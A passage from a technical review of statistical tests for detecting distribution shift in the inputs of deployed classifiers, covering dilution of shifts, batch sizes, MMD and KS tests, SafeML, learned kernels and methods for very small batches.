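When only a fraction ε of the inputs shift, every integral probability metric falls to ε times its value when all of them shift. The noise hardly changes, so the number of inputs needed to detect the shift grows by about 1/ε². This is four times as many if half of the inputs shift, and a hundred times as many if a tenth do. For example, if a feature moves by 0.5 standard deviations in a tenth of the inputs, the mean of the whole batch moves by 0.05 standard deviations. Detecting this takes about 2,470 inputs, compared with 25 when every input shifts. Monitoring software that reports the squared MMD would show a hundredth of the value it shows when every input shifts.

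A small batch may also contain no shifted inputs at all. If a tenth of deployed inputs come from R, 12% of batches of 20 contain only ordinary inputs, and no test can detect the shift from those batches.

Dilution does less harm when the foreign inputs are extreme and the operator uses a suitable test. Suppose a tenth of the inputs have a feature value five standard deviations above the mean. An ordinary input from a normal distribution exceeds four standard deviations about once in 30,000 times, so a single such value is good evidence of a change. A batch of 16 contains at least one foreign input 81% of the time, so an alarm for any value above four standard deviations needs only 16 inputs for a power of 80%. The KS test needs far more, because its true distance cannot exceed 0.1 when only a tenth of the inputs shift, however far they move, and its threshold does not fall to 0.1 until the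 batch contains about 185 inputs. Rabanser and colleagues suggested outlier detection for this situation. Scoring single inputs would hardly help with the shift of 0.5, because no individual value looks unusual.

### Estimation error and power

Theorists often study how quickly an estimate of an integral probability metric approaches the true distance as the samples grow. For the MMD, Gretton and colleagues prove that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for two groups of n inputs, whatever the number of features. Sriperumbudur and colleagues saw the same in simulations.

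With many features, the Wasserstein-1 distance between a sample and the distribution it came from shrinks slowly as the sample grows. Turning the distribution into n sampled points means moving all its mass to those points, so the Wasserstein-1 distance is at least the average distance from a random input to the nearest sampled point. If the inputs fill a unit cube in d dimensions, each sampled point covers about 1/n of the volume, a region about n^(−1/d) wide. For d above 2, the error shrinks at about this rate. Halving it takes four times as many inputs with one feature, where the rate is 1/√n, but about 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many with ten features. If the inputs lie close to a lower-dimensional surface, the dimension of that surface replaces d.

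A slow estimation rate does not by itself make a test weak. A permutation test does not need an accurate estimate of the true distance, because it compares the observed distance with distances from reshuffled data, which contain the same excess. Its sensitivity depends on how much the distance varies around its usual level. If all inputs lie within a region of diameter L, replacing one input in a batch of n changes the Wasserstein-1 distance by at most L/n. With a very large reference set, the standard deviation of the distance is therefore at most L/(2√n) in any number of dimensions. The distance between unshifted samples can thus be large but fairly stable, so a shift that raises it slightly can trigger an alarm. The estimation rate does not show how far a given shift raises the distance.

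A fast convergence rate does not guarantee power either. An error of 0.05 in the estimated MMD matters little if the true distance is 0.5, but it can hide a distance of 0.01. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, argue that confusing the accuracy of the estimate with the power of the test led people to believe that the MMD and the energy distance work well in high dimensions.

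### The effect of many features

Reddi and colleagues point out that power in a simulation can rise, fall or stay level as features are added, depending on how the shift changes with the number of features. Suppose both distributions are normal and the mean of the first feature differs by 1 between them. With 100 features, the experimenter could shift only the first feature or all 100. Gretton and colleagues shifted all of them and found that power fell very slowly as features were added. In another set of experiments, some of the same researchers shifted only one feature, and power fell quickly.

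Reddi and colleagues keep the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions constant as they add features, to make the comparison fair. They chose this divergence because it measures how hard the distributions are to tell apart in principle. For independent normal features with a standard deviation of 1, the divergence equals half the squared length of the mean shift. Shifting the mean of one feature by 1 gives a divergence of 0.5 however many features there are, while shifting the means of all 100 features by 1 gives 50, which makes the problem far easier.

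Under this rule, the power of the MMD fell as the number of features grew in each of their simulations. They compared normal distributions with different means, normal distributions that differed in the variance of one feature, and heavier-tailed Laplace distributions with different means. They tried a wide range of kernel widths, and power declined with all of them. The median distance between inputs was the best width for the normal distributions with different means, but much larger widths did better for the Laplace distributions.

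The true MMD between the original and shifted data shrinks as features are added, which makes a shift harder to detect in a small batch. With a kernel width near the median distance, moving the mean of one normal feature by 1 gives a squared MMD of about 0.028 with 10 features, 0.0030 with 100 and 0.0003 with 1,000. If the width is much too small, the MMD shrinks exponentially with the number of features. Detection doesn't become harder as quickly as these values suggest, because the variation in the estimate also shrinks as features are added, although more slowly.

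The same five researchers took both effects into account a year later. Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs*, derived the power of the MMD with a wide Gaussian kernel when the two distributions differ only in their means. For n inputs in each group, d uncorrelated features with equal variances and a small shift, it is approximately

Φ(−z + nΨ²/√(8d)).

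Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, z is 1.645 for a false alarm rate of 5%, and Ψ is the length of the mean shift in standard deviations. The number of features, d, appears under a square root, so a hundred times as many features require ten times as many inputs. When nΨ² is much larger than d, the number of features no longer matters.

Their analysis also covers the best test for an operator who does not know which way the mean will move. The figures below are for this test with a very large reference set, a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power.

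| Number of features | Batch needed if one feature moves by 0.5 | Batch needed if every feature moves by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 31 |
| 10 | 65 | 7 |
| 100 | about 160 | 2 |
| 1,000 | about 470 | 1 |

An operator who knew which feature would move could test that feature alone and would need 31 inputs in every row of the middle column. The inputs beyond 31 are needed because the operator doesn't know which feature will move. When every feature moves, each one adds evidence, so a tiny batch is enough. The last column understates the batch size needed for real data, where features are usually correlated and 100 of them provide much less than 100 independent pieces of evidence.

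In 2015, Ramdas and colleagues proved that, for uncorrelated normal features with equal variances, no test can guarantee higher power than the MMD against mean shifts of a given length in an unknown direction. Replacing the MMD with another general test would therefore not remove the decline in power. They also showed that the MMD and a version of the energy distance match the power of a test designed only for differences in means, so in this setting an operator loses no power by choosing a test that can also detect other changes. The proof requires a kernel wider than the median distance, but their simulations suggest that the result also holds when the width equals the median. The proof does not cover shifts in variance or shape, which they expect to require larger samples.

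Approximating the MMD to save computation makes a shift even harder to detect in a small batch. With 20 inputs in each group, the fastest approximation averages 10 terms, while the full version uses all 190 pairs of positions. Ramdas and colleagues found that power rises steadily with computation, so an operator with a small batch should use the full version.

### Choosing a batch size in SafeML

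Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues (2020) proposed *SafeML*, a method for monitoring classifiers in safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars. It stores the cumulative distribution of each feature in the training data, separately for every class. In operation, the system collects a buffer of inputs, sorts them by predicted class and measures their distance from the stored distributions. It can use several distances, including KS, Wasserstein and Anderson–Darling, which gives more weight to the tails. The system accepts the classifier's predictions if the distance is small, and can switch to an alternative or hand control to a person if it is large.

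The distances gave mixed results as estimates of the classifier's accuracy. On an artificial dataset with two features, the estimate based on the KS distance was about 93% for four classifiers whose lowest accuracy across the test rounds was between 97% and nearly 100%. For a linear classifier, which is unsuited to that dataset, the estimate was 77% and the lowest accuracy was 51%, and overestimates like this are the dangerous kind of error for a safety monitor.

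Aslansefat and colleagues require the buffer to hold enough inputs to give a reliable distance, but they give no rule for choosing its size. Sorting the inputs by class makes this harder. A buffer of 120 traffic signs spread evenly over the 43 classes of a German benchmark has fewer than three signs per class.

Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022), in *Keep your Distance*, set out to provide both a batch size and a threshold. Using the driving simulator CARLA, they trained classifiers to recognise whether a simulated driver was safe, moderate or dangerous. They chose the batch size with a power analysis, like the one behind n ≈ 6.2/δ². They measured the shift between their training and test data with Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by their standard deviation, which is the same quantity as δ. The largest batch size from the analysis was 91. They multiplied this by 1.3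 as a margin and settled on 120 inputs, or four seconds of simulation at 30 frames per second.

The calculation treats the inputs as independent, but consecutive frames of a drive resemble each other. If the correlation between a feature's values k frames apart is 0.9^k, then 120 frames give an estimate of its mean about as precise as one from 120 × (1 − 0.9)/(1 + 0.9), or about 6, independent inputs. Taking the effect size from existing training and test data is also questionable, because the batch size then depends on how much those two datasets differ. An operator would do better to start from the smallest shift that matters in use. Cohen's d also describes only a difference in means, so the batch size may not be right for the KS distance or for other kinds of change.

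To set the threshold, Farhad and colleagues measured the distance between the inputs that the classifier got wrong during development and a sample of the training data. They started the threshold at this distance and raised it in steps of a tenth of a standard deviation, checking the alarms at each step. An alarm counted as correct if the classifier had got all 120 inputs in the batch wrong, and as false if it had got 96 (80%) right. These criteria leave out batches between the two extremes, such as one in which half of the answers are wrong.

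With the moderate driver profile, they found a suitable threshold for every distance except KS. With the dangerous profile, the trade-off between correct and false alarms was much worse, and results were similar in two other simulated towns. The noise in a batch of 120 may partly explain why the KS distance failed. For one of their classifiers, the average KS distance from the training data was 0.083 for wrongly classified inputs and 0.019 for correctly classified ones. Chance alone produces distances of up to 0.12 in 95% of batches of this size, according to the formula above.

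They also tested the method on the German traffic signs. Their network was right 99.73% of the time, which left too few errors to study, so they removed one class and treated its signs as foreign inputs. A suitable threshold then completely separated correct from incorrect classifications. This task was easier because most of the incorrect classifications were of signs from the one class the network had never learned.

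In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) list robotics and drone inspection of wind turbine blades among the method's later uses, and note that DIN SPEC 92005, a German industry specification on uncertainty in machine learning, cites it. Their own system, which controls a simulated convoy of vehicles that read traffic signs, checks each image individually instead of in a batch. It uses the Wasserstein distance to compare the image's pixel values in the red, green and blue channels with those of training images from the predicted class, and flags the image as unreliable if the p-value for any channel is 0.01 or lower.

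The thousands of pixel values in a single image are not independent. Pixels in a dark photograph are nearly all dark, so their distribution differs from that of the whole class even if dark photographs are common in the training data. A test that treats the pixels as independent will probably flag many ordinary images. In a table of ten cases, the monitor flagged eight, including two signs that the classifier had read correctly. Arshadizadeh and colleagues consider such false alarms acceptable because the vehicle only falls back to a more cautious mode. They also report that the monitor sometimes missed unreliable predictions.

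## The features on which the test is run

The batch size a test needs depends on how much the shift changes what the test measures. Most pixel values in a raw image change little under a given shift and mainly add noise, which is one reason to compress inputs into features before testing. The choice of features can matter more than the choice of distance.

Compressing inputs into features can hide a shift from the test. Let φ be the function that turns an input x into features. A test on φ(x) can only compare averages of functions of the form f(φ(x)), which is a smaller class than all functions of x. If the features have the same distribution before and after the shift, none of these averages changes, and the test raises alarms no more often than it would without a shift, however large the batch. For example, if the feature extractor averages the red, green and blue values of each pixel,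 the test cannot detect a faulty camera that swaps red and blue, although the fault might well confuse a classifier of traffic signs.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are trivial to construct, but expect them to arise very rarely by accident. They do not offer their tests as a defence against an attacker who constructs one. Arnal, Hensel and colleagues (2024), in *MAGDiff*, add that a generic shift in the inputs also changes the distribution of the features, provided the features are not constant, but they cannot say by how much. The more common problem is probably a shift that survives compression but becomes too small to detect from the batch.

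Testing the features one at a time can also miss a change in how they vary together, as Seldon's documentation describes. Suppose two temperature sensors on a machine are normally either both warm or both cold, and after a fault one is warm whenever the other is cold. Each sensor is still warm half the time, so a separate KS test on each one finds no change. The MMD, computed on both readings together, would detect the fault easily.

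For text, Seldon recommends running the test on embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent a passage. The result then depends on how that model was trained as well as on the text, so strictly speaking the test measures a change in the embeddings rather than in the text itself.

### Detection rates by batch size

Later studies often use as a baseline the comparison that Rabanser and colleagues ran on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They simulated ten kinds of shift. Some added noise to the images or rotated, moved and enlarged them. Others removed images of one class or made adversarial changes, which are small alterations computed to mislead a classifier. They applied each shift to 10%, 50% and 100% of the images concerned. They drew batches of 10 to 10,000 images, tested at the 5% significance level and repeated the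 experiments on five random splits of the data.

The study compared several kinds of features. The classifier outputs are the ten probabilities from a network trained to recognise the ten classes. The untrained autoencoder is a network with random weights that reduces each image to 32 numbers. The domain classifier is a classifier test like that of Koch and colleagues, trained on half of the data and tested on the other half. The table shows the share of all simulated shifts that each combination detected.

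| Test and features | 10 inputs | 50 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS, classifier outputs | 19% | 47% | 47% | 51% | 70% | 79% |
| KS, untrained autoencoder | 12% | 27% | 33% | 41% | 56% | 77% |
| KS, raw pixels | 3% | 26% | 36% | 41% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD, untrained autoencoder | 20% | 40% | 43% | 45% | 61% | – |
| MMD, classifier outputs | 16% | 25% | 35% | 35% | 50% | – |
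| MMD, raw pixels | 14% | 22% | 28% | 32% | 55% | – |
| Chi-squared, predicted class only | 3% | 12% | 22% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 11% | 21% | 28% | 51% | 67% |

KS tests on the classifier outputs did best overall, which is convenient because an operator who monitors a classifier already has them. There are no MMD results for 10,000 inputs because of its running time. With 10 inputs, even the best combinations missed four out of five shifts.

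Which features work best depends on the test. With 50 inputs, the KS test did far better than the MMD on the classifier outputs, while the MMD did better on the autoencoder features. This is probably because a good classifier's outputs are mostly close to 0 or 1. The KS test depends only on the order of the values, so it can detect a general fall from 0.9999 to 0.99. A Gaussian kernel of ordinary width barely distinguishes those values. Keeping only the predicted class discards this information, and the detection rate at 50 inputs falls from 47% to 12%.

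Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that separate KS tests did as well as the MMD, because running many tests requires a stricter threshold for each. They used the Bonferroni correction, which raises an alarm only if the smallest p-value among K features is below 0.05/K. Under the formula in the previous section, this correction raises the KS threshold less than dividing by K might suggest. For a batch of 50 and a very large reference set, the threshold is 0.19 with one feature, 0.24 with ten and 0.32 with the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Detecting the same KS distance therefore takes 1.6 times as many inputs with ten features as with one, and 2.8 times as many with 784. When the features are strongly correlated, however, the correction is too strict. According to Seldon's documentation, the false alarm rate can then be lower than intended by a factor of up to the number of features.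 This also reduces the test's power.

The domain classifier did badly with small batches because it has to learn the shift from half of the images, which leaves only the other half for the test. With a batch of 10 and as many reference images, the test uses five images from each source. The classifier must label at least nine of these ten images correctly to beat chance at the 5% level. Even a classifier with a true accuracy of 70% would do so only 15% of the time.

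### Which shifts are hard to detect

The averages combine shifts that a test detects almost at once with others that it hardly ever detects. These are the rates for KS tests on the classifier outputs:

| Shift | 10 inputs | 50 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch contains a single class, some images also altered | 67% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Large rotations, movements and enlargements | 30% | 70% | 77% | 87% | 97% | 100% |
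| Adversarial changes | 13% | 40% | 53% | 77% | 83% | 90% |
| Images of one class removed | 0% | 7% | 7% | 33% | 40% | 70% |
| Slight noise | 0% | 3% | 7% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Each of these rates seems to come from only 30 trials (two datasets, three fractions and five splits), so a difference of 10 percentage points may be due to chance. The rates for removing a class also average over removing 10%, 50% and 100% of its images, which differ greatly in difficulty. With ten equally common classes, the output for the removed class is high for about 10% of reference images. If the batch contains no images of that class, the KS distance for that output is about 0.1, and the threshold for ten features falls to 0.1 only at a batch size of about 300 images. Detecting the removal of half the class takes about 1,300 images, and detecting the removal of a tenth takes about 36,000. The measured rates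 fit this calculation. They are close to a third at 500 images, as expected if the test detected only complete removal, and close to two thirds at 10,000, as expected if it also detected the removal of half the class.

The fraction of affected images had a similarly large effect. When a shift affected every image, KS tests on the classifier outputs detected 41% of shifts with 20 inputs and 61% with 50. When it affected a tenth of them, comparable rates required 500 inputs (44%) and 10,000 inputs (66%), or 25 and 200 times as many. The rule for mixed batches derived earlier predicts a factor of 100, but these rates are averages over many different shifts, so they can't be expected to match it closely.

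Rabanser and colleagues also ran the tests without a shift to check for false alarms, but they did not tabulate the false-alarm rates. This makes the lowest detection rates hard to interpret. With 10 inputs, for example, the MMD on autoencoder features detected slight noise 3% of the time, but a test at the 5% level can raise an alarm up to 5% of the time when there is no shift.

### Outputs, embeddings and activations

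A classifier also offers the numbers it computes on the way to its outputs. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, compared two choices on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One was the classifier's outputs and the other its embeddings, here the values in the layer just before the outputs. They measured the AUROC, in this case the probability that a shifted batch receives a higher score than an unshifted one, so 50% is chance. These are averages over several shifts for ResNet50, a widely used image classifier:

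| Test and features | 10 inputs | 50 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS, outputs | 61% | 87% | 100% |
| KS, embeddings | 72% | 81% | 86% |
| MMD, outputs | 54% | 73% | 85% |
| MMD, embeddings | 75% | 87% | 83% |

Both tests worked better on the embeddings with a batch of 10, but the KS test worked clearly better on the outputs with a batch of 1,000. An operator who chose features in a trial with large batches could therefore choose the wrong ones for small batches. The MMD was at a disadvantage in this comparison because the researchers limited its reference set to 1,000 images to save computation, while the KS test used 49,000.

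Bar-Shalom and colleagues propose a test on a single feature, the classifier's confidence, measured by how evenly it spreads its probabilities over the classes. They choose several confidence levels, each exceeded by a known share of the reference images (40%, for example), and check whether a smaller share of the batch exceeds them. With ResNet50, this gave an AUROC of 78% for a batch of 10 images and 95% for 50. The test counts only falls in confidence, so it would not detect a shift that makes the classifier more confident. AUROC also doesn't measure how many false alarms an operator would get at a given threshold. The false alarm rate is a concern here because the test computes its p-value by treating several checks on the same image as separate observations.

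Arnal and colleagues looked for features deeper inside the classifier, because each layer may discard some information. For every connection in a layer, they multiply its weight by the value passing through it, and they put the products in a table. They average these tables over the training images of each class, which gives ten average tables for a ten-class problem. The features of a new image, which they call MAGDiff, are the ten distances between its table and the average tables. They then apply KS tests with the Bonferroni correction, as Rabanser and colleagues did, so the two methods differ only in their features.

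Across several datasets and types of shift, MAGDiff detected an average of 41% of shifts with 100 images, compared with 25% for the classifier outputs. With 10 images the rates were 7% and 4%, so neither was of much use. The differences were largest for blurred digits. When the strongest blur affected half of a batch of 100, MAGDiff detected it 92% of the time, compared with 5% for the classifier outputs.

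The threshold may account for part of the smaller differences. Under the weakest noise, the test on classifier outputs raised practically no alarms in 1,500 repetitions. A 5% test should raise some even without a shift, so this one was evidently stricter than intended, while MAGDiff's alarm rate of 7% suggests that its test was not. The threshold can't explain a gap between 92% and 5%. MAGDiff brought no improvement when only the proportions of the classes changed, as Arnal and colleagues had expected, because the outputs already summarise the network's information about the class. Using both sets of features together did not help much either, which they attribute to the stricter correction needed when more tests are run.

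### Learning a kernel

All these features were fixed before the shift occurred. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, instead train a neural network φ to find features that separate the two sets of data at hand, and build a kernel from them:

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] q(x, y).

Here κ is a Gaussian kernel on the features, q is a Gaussian kernel on the raw inputs, and ε is between 0 and 1. Because ε is above zero, q still compares the inputs even where φ discards a difference, so the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. This removes the blind spot in principle, but a small batch would rarely reveal a shift that only q captures.

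An example with points in nine clusters illustrates the advantage of a learned kernel. The clusters have the same centres in both distributions, but they are round in one and stretched in various directions in the other. An ordinary Gaussian kernel treats all directions alike, so it needs many points to detect the difference. A learned kernel can measure similarity differently in each cluster.

Training maximises an estimate of MMD²/σ, where σ describes how much the estimated squared MMD varies from sample to sample when there is a shift. For n inputs in each group and an alarm threshold r on n times that estimate, the power is approximately

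Φ(√n MMD²/σ − r/(√n σ)).

For large n the first term dominates, so the kernel with the highest MMD²/σ gives the most powerful test. Maximising the MMD alone would not account for the noise, and multiplying the kernel by a large constant would raise the MMD without changing the test.

Liu and colleagues show that a test based on a classifier's accuracy is equivalent to an MMD test with a kernel that depends only on which side of the decision boundary each input lies. Such a test counts a confident answer and a near guess alike, which adds noise. To separate the effects of the kernel and the training, they compared 400 real MNIST digits with 400 generated by another network. A test that counted correct answers detected the difference 65% of the time, and one that compared the classifier's average output on the two sets detected it 71% of the time. Training the same kind of function to maximise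 the test's power, rather than to classify, raised this to 94%, and the full learned kernel reached 99.6%.

With 200 digits of each kind, the learned kernel detected the difference 56% of the time, compared with 19% for a Gaussian kernel whose width was also tuned for power. The difference was subtler in measurements from simulated particle collisions, and the learned kernel had no advantage at 1,000 inputs, detecting it 11% of the time compared with 13% for the Gaussian kernel. Both kernels needed 10,000 inputs to detect it every time.

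The researchers also compared the test images of CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-10.1, a later attempt to collect equivalent images. They trained the kernel on 1,000 images from each set and tested it on 1,031 others. It detected a difference in 74% of trials, compared with 32% for the tuned Gaussian kernel and 45% for classifier accuracy. The two sets look so alike that an earlier classifier test by CIFAR-10.1's creators found no difference. These results all came from far more inputs than many deployments can collect in time.

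### The cost of splitting a small batch

As with a classifier test, the inputs used to train the kernel can't also be used in the test, because the kernel may have fitted chance differences between the samples. A permutation test could account for this only if a new kernel were trained after every reshuffle. Liu and colleagues therefore train the kernel on one part of the data and run the permutation test on the rest, as most later methods do.

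Splitting the batch between training and testing barely reduces detection when the batch is large. Suppose that training finds the ideal feature, which the shift moves by 0.5 standard deviations, and that the reference set is very large. If half of a batch of 200 goes to training, a test on the other 100 inputs still detects the shift almost every time. With a batch of 20, a test on the remaining 10 inputs detects it 47% of the time, while a test on all 20 would have detected it 72% of the time if the operator had known the feature in advance. To make up for losing half the batch, a learned feature must respond to the shift 1.4 times as strongly as the best feature available without training.

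A small training set is also unlikely to find the ideal feature. Suppose there are 100 independent features, the shift moves one of them by 0.5 standard deviations, and the operator learns a sum of all 100, weighted by the observed differences in means. With 10 training inputs, chance differences in the other 99 features outweigh the real difference, and the shift moves the learned sum by only about 0.08 standard deviations. With 1,000 inputs, it moves the sum by about 0.42. *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) warns that kernels also overfit when there are too few training samples.

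Assuming perfect training, Liu and colleagues derive that the number of training inputs should grow in proportion to (N√log N)^(3/4), where N is the total number of inputs. Sixteen times as much data therefore requires slightly more than eight times as many training inputs, so the share used for training should shrink as the dataset grows. This puts small batches at a disadvantage, because they would have to give up the largest share.

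### Ways around the split

One approach is to make better use of both parts. The test of Kübler and colleagues learns a single witness function on the training part and compares its average values on the held-out parts of the two samples. *AutoML Two-Sample Test* (2022) simplifies the training. It labels inputs 1 or 0 according to their source, fits a function to these labels by minimising the squared error, and obtains the p-value by permutation. An operator can therefore use standard software for fitting prediction models. The held-out part only has to show whether two averages differ, but it is still only part of the batch. Newer methods, such as *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests* (2026), also test on only part of the batch. *DUAL* (2025) learns several different kernels and combines them. It acknowledges that splitting leaves fewer inputs for the test, but argues that better kernels can make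 up for this.

*Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting* (2020) uses all the data both to choose the kernel and to run the test, and corrects the threshold for this reuse. The correction needs an estimate that follows a normal distribution, so the method relies on the fast approximation of the MMD, which loses too much power on small batches.

Aggregation avoids training altogether. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) describes MMDAgg, which computes the MMD with several fixed kernels on the full sample and raises an alarm if any of them exceeds its cut-off. It uses one set of reshuffles to estimate how large each MMD gets by chance, and a second set to adjust all the cut-offs together until the overall false alarm rate is the intended one. Unlike the Bonferroni correction, this adjustment accounts for the fact that kernels of similar width tend to raise the same false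 alarms. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) uses 1,999 reshuffles for each set in its comparisons, which is manageable with a small batch. With aggregation, the operator doesn't have to guess a kernel width, but the test can only use the kernels on its list.

An operator can also learn the features from other data before deployment. *Meta Two-Sample Testing* proposes learning a kernel from related tasks with plentiful data. For a camera system, the developers could train a kernel to recognise blur, fog and changes of lens in altered reference images. The whole batch would then be available for the test, and a permutation test would remain valid because the batch was not used to choose the kernel. Liu and colleagues point out that the success of borrowed features depends on how well they suit the actual shift, which is hard to know in advance. For small batches, however,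 the gain from testing on every input probably outweighs this risk, at least when the operator can name the likely shifts.

### Open-source detectors on aerial images

Most operators would use existing software for these tests. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tried two open-source libraries, Seldon's Alibi-Detect and NannyML, on batches of 16, 32 and 64 aerial photographs. They trained classifiers on one collection of scenes and took the deployed images from two others, keeping only the classes that the collections shared. They used the values just before the classification layer as features. The shift reduced their smallest classifier's accuracy from 98% to 84% on one of the new collections.

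Larger batches generally gave higher detection rates on that collection, but the methods differed widely. Alibi-Detect's Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up the squared gaps between two cumulative curves instead of taking the largest gap, had consistently high rates even with 16 images. NannyML's Hellinger distance had low rates with small batches and higher rates with larger ones. A detector could also behave differently with another classifier or collection, so Almansour and Tonguz advise choosing a method under the conditions in which it will run.

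High detection rates with 16 images imply a large shift. Even a test on a single well-chosen feature needs that feature to move by about 0.6 standard deviations to reach 80% power at this batch size (n ≈ 6.2/δ²), and separate tests on many features need a larger shift. Every image in these batches also came from the new collection, so the results do not cover mixed batches. Almansour and Tonguz acknowledge that two independently collected datasets usually differ in several ways at once, such as geography, camera and resolution.

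The comparison is also one-sided, because they scored these tests only on shifted batches. A detector that raised an alarm for every batch would have scored 100%. Without the alarm rate on unshifted batches of the same size, we can't tell whether a high score reflects a sensitive test or a loose threshold. This is a particular concern when comparing libraries. *Open-Source Drift Detection Tools in Action* (2024) warns that even the KS test can give different results in different tools, because they prepare the data, compute the statistic and set the threshold differently.

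Almansour and Tonguz also timed each detector, since a drone may have little time to react and little computing power on board. Alibi-Detect's KS test was faster than NannyML's. Alibi-Detect's MMD test was faster still because it ran on a graphics processor, even though it needs more arithmetic. Methods that score single images took between 0.15 and 3.7 milliseconds per image, but separated old scenes from new ones only moderately well, with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.77.

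These times exclude collecting the batch, and how long that takes depends on the application. A drone that takes one photograph per second needs 16 seconds to fill the smallest batch and more than a minute to fill the largest. For such a drone, a test that works with fewer images would save far more time than a faster computation.

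## Tests designed for very small batches

Methods based on integral probability metrics usually need batches of 50 or more inputs, according to Dong, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Mean Discrepancy for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They also mention 1,000 or more rounds of computation per batch, though these take little time when the batch is small. Fewer than 50 inputs can be enough when the shift is large. By the formula n ≈ 6.2/δ², 50 are enough if the best available feature moves by 0.35 standard deviations. Guille-Escuret and colleagues ran an ordinary MMD test on batches of five photographs and reached an AUROC (the probability that a shifted batch gets a higher score than an unshifted one) of 97.6%. The shift was large, because their reference data were photographs of all kinds from ImageNet, while the shifted batches showed only plants.

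Detecting a smaller shift from a handful of inputs requires information from outside the batch. This information can come from a trained network, labelled training data or examples of shifted inputs. Methods for small batches differ mainly in which of these they need.

### Fixed witness functions

Dong and colleagues skip the search for the best witness function. Each layer of an image classifier has many channels, and each channel applies one small filter at every position in the image, producing a grid of values called activations. They treat every channel as a ready-made witness function and compare its average activation on the batch with its average on the training data:

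NMD_c = (1/(nd²)) Σᵢ Σ_p f_c(xᵢ)_p − μ_c.

Here f_c(xᵢ)_p is the activation of channel c at position p of image i, n is the batch size, the grid has d × d positions, and μ_c is the training average. NMD stands for neural mean discrepancy.

Most image classifiers already store μ_c, because batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales each channel during training, keeps a running average of the activations. After each training step, it typically updates this average to 0.99 times the old value plus 0.01 times the latest one. The test therefore needs no reference images in operation. For networks without batch normalisation, one pass over the training data gives the averages. In both cases the averages come from images the network was trained on, so new images from the same source may give slightly different values. An operator should set the alarm threshold on unshifted images the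 network was not trained on.

The simplest version of the method averages the absolute values of NMD_c over all channels. This average is still an integral probability metric. Its function class contains every average of the channels with a plus or minus sign on each, and the best witness uses the signs that make each channel's difference positive.

Dong and colleagues trained ResNet-34, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10. They drew 100 batches each from the CIFAR-10 test images and from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. At four images per batch, the score separated the two datasets with an AUROC of 99.9%. The same network with random weights could not separate them reliably even at eight images per batch, so the result depends on what the network learned in training.

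With 100 batches of each kind there are 10,000 pairs, so an AUROC of 99.9% means that about ten pairs were in the wrong order. AUROC is the area under the curve of detection rate against false alarm rate. It does not fix a false alarm rate, but a value this high limits the errors at some thresholds. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the detection rate must be at least 98%. If it were lower, the area lost at false alarm rates up to 5% would exceed 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1%. The same argument guarantees nothing at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and 100 unshifted batches are too few to measure a rate that low.

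The main reservation is that house numbers look nothing like the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. If the score behaved like the mean of a normally distributed feature, the feature would have to move by about 2.2 standard deviations to give an AUROC of 99.9% with four images. A single image would then give an AUROC of 94%. Detectors that score one image at a time do about that well on these two datasets. Dong and colleagues list four earlier ones that had no access to shifted examples and reached AUROCs between 90.6% and 99.5%. The experiment therefore shows that activation averages make good witness functions for a large shift, but not that they would detect a small one.

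This score will probably work less well when the shift is small. A channel's mean over four unshifted images differs from μ_c by about 0.40 standard deviations on average, just by chance. The expected absolute difference rises only to 0.43 if a shift moves the channel by 0.2 standard deviations, but to 1.01 if it moves the channel by a full standard deviation. Averaging over thousands of channels reduces the noise, but less than it would if the channels were independent, because many respond to the same things. Channels with large activations also dominate the score, since it does not divide by each channel's standard deviation.

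### Single images and examples of the shift

To improve on the plain average, Dong and colleagues train a small classifier on the list of channel differences. It learns which channels matter and how they vary together, and it works on a single image. Trained on real examples from CIFAR-100, which contains photographs similar to those in CIFAR-10 but of other objects, it separated the two collections with an AUROC of 95.4%. However, the training requires examples of both normal and shifted images, and an operator would rarely have examples of a shift that has not happened yet.

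For that case they make artificial examples by cutting each CIFAR-10 image into 16 blocks and shuffling them. A detector trained on these examples had an AUROC of 90.1% on CIFAR-100. If the paper follows the usual convention for this measure, the detector caught 64% of CIFAR-100 images at a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images. That is impressive for a single image, but every CIFAR-100 image shows an object from outside the classifier's ten classes. If only the proportions of familiar images changed, as at the retinal clinic described earlier, each image would still look ordinary.

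Training on real examples of one shift can also help detect others. A detector trained with CIFAR-100 as the example shift reached AUROCs of 98.5% to 99.2% on four image collections absent from its training data. These collections, which included SVHN and a set of textures, are probably easier to tell from CIFAR-10 than CIFAR-100 is. With only 25 ordinary and 25 shifted training images, the method still outperformed its competitors, although the more complex of its two classifiers began to overfit.

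The trained detector is hard to compare with kernel methods because it had more information. It learned from examples labelled as ordinary or shifted, whereas the kernel methods scored each image only by its similarity to ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, using a four-layer network, the detector had an AUROC of 99.9% and the best kernel method 84.9%. Part of that difference probably comes from the labelled examples.

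### Whether image positions count as extra data

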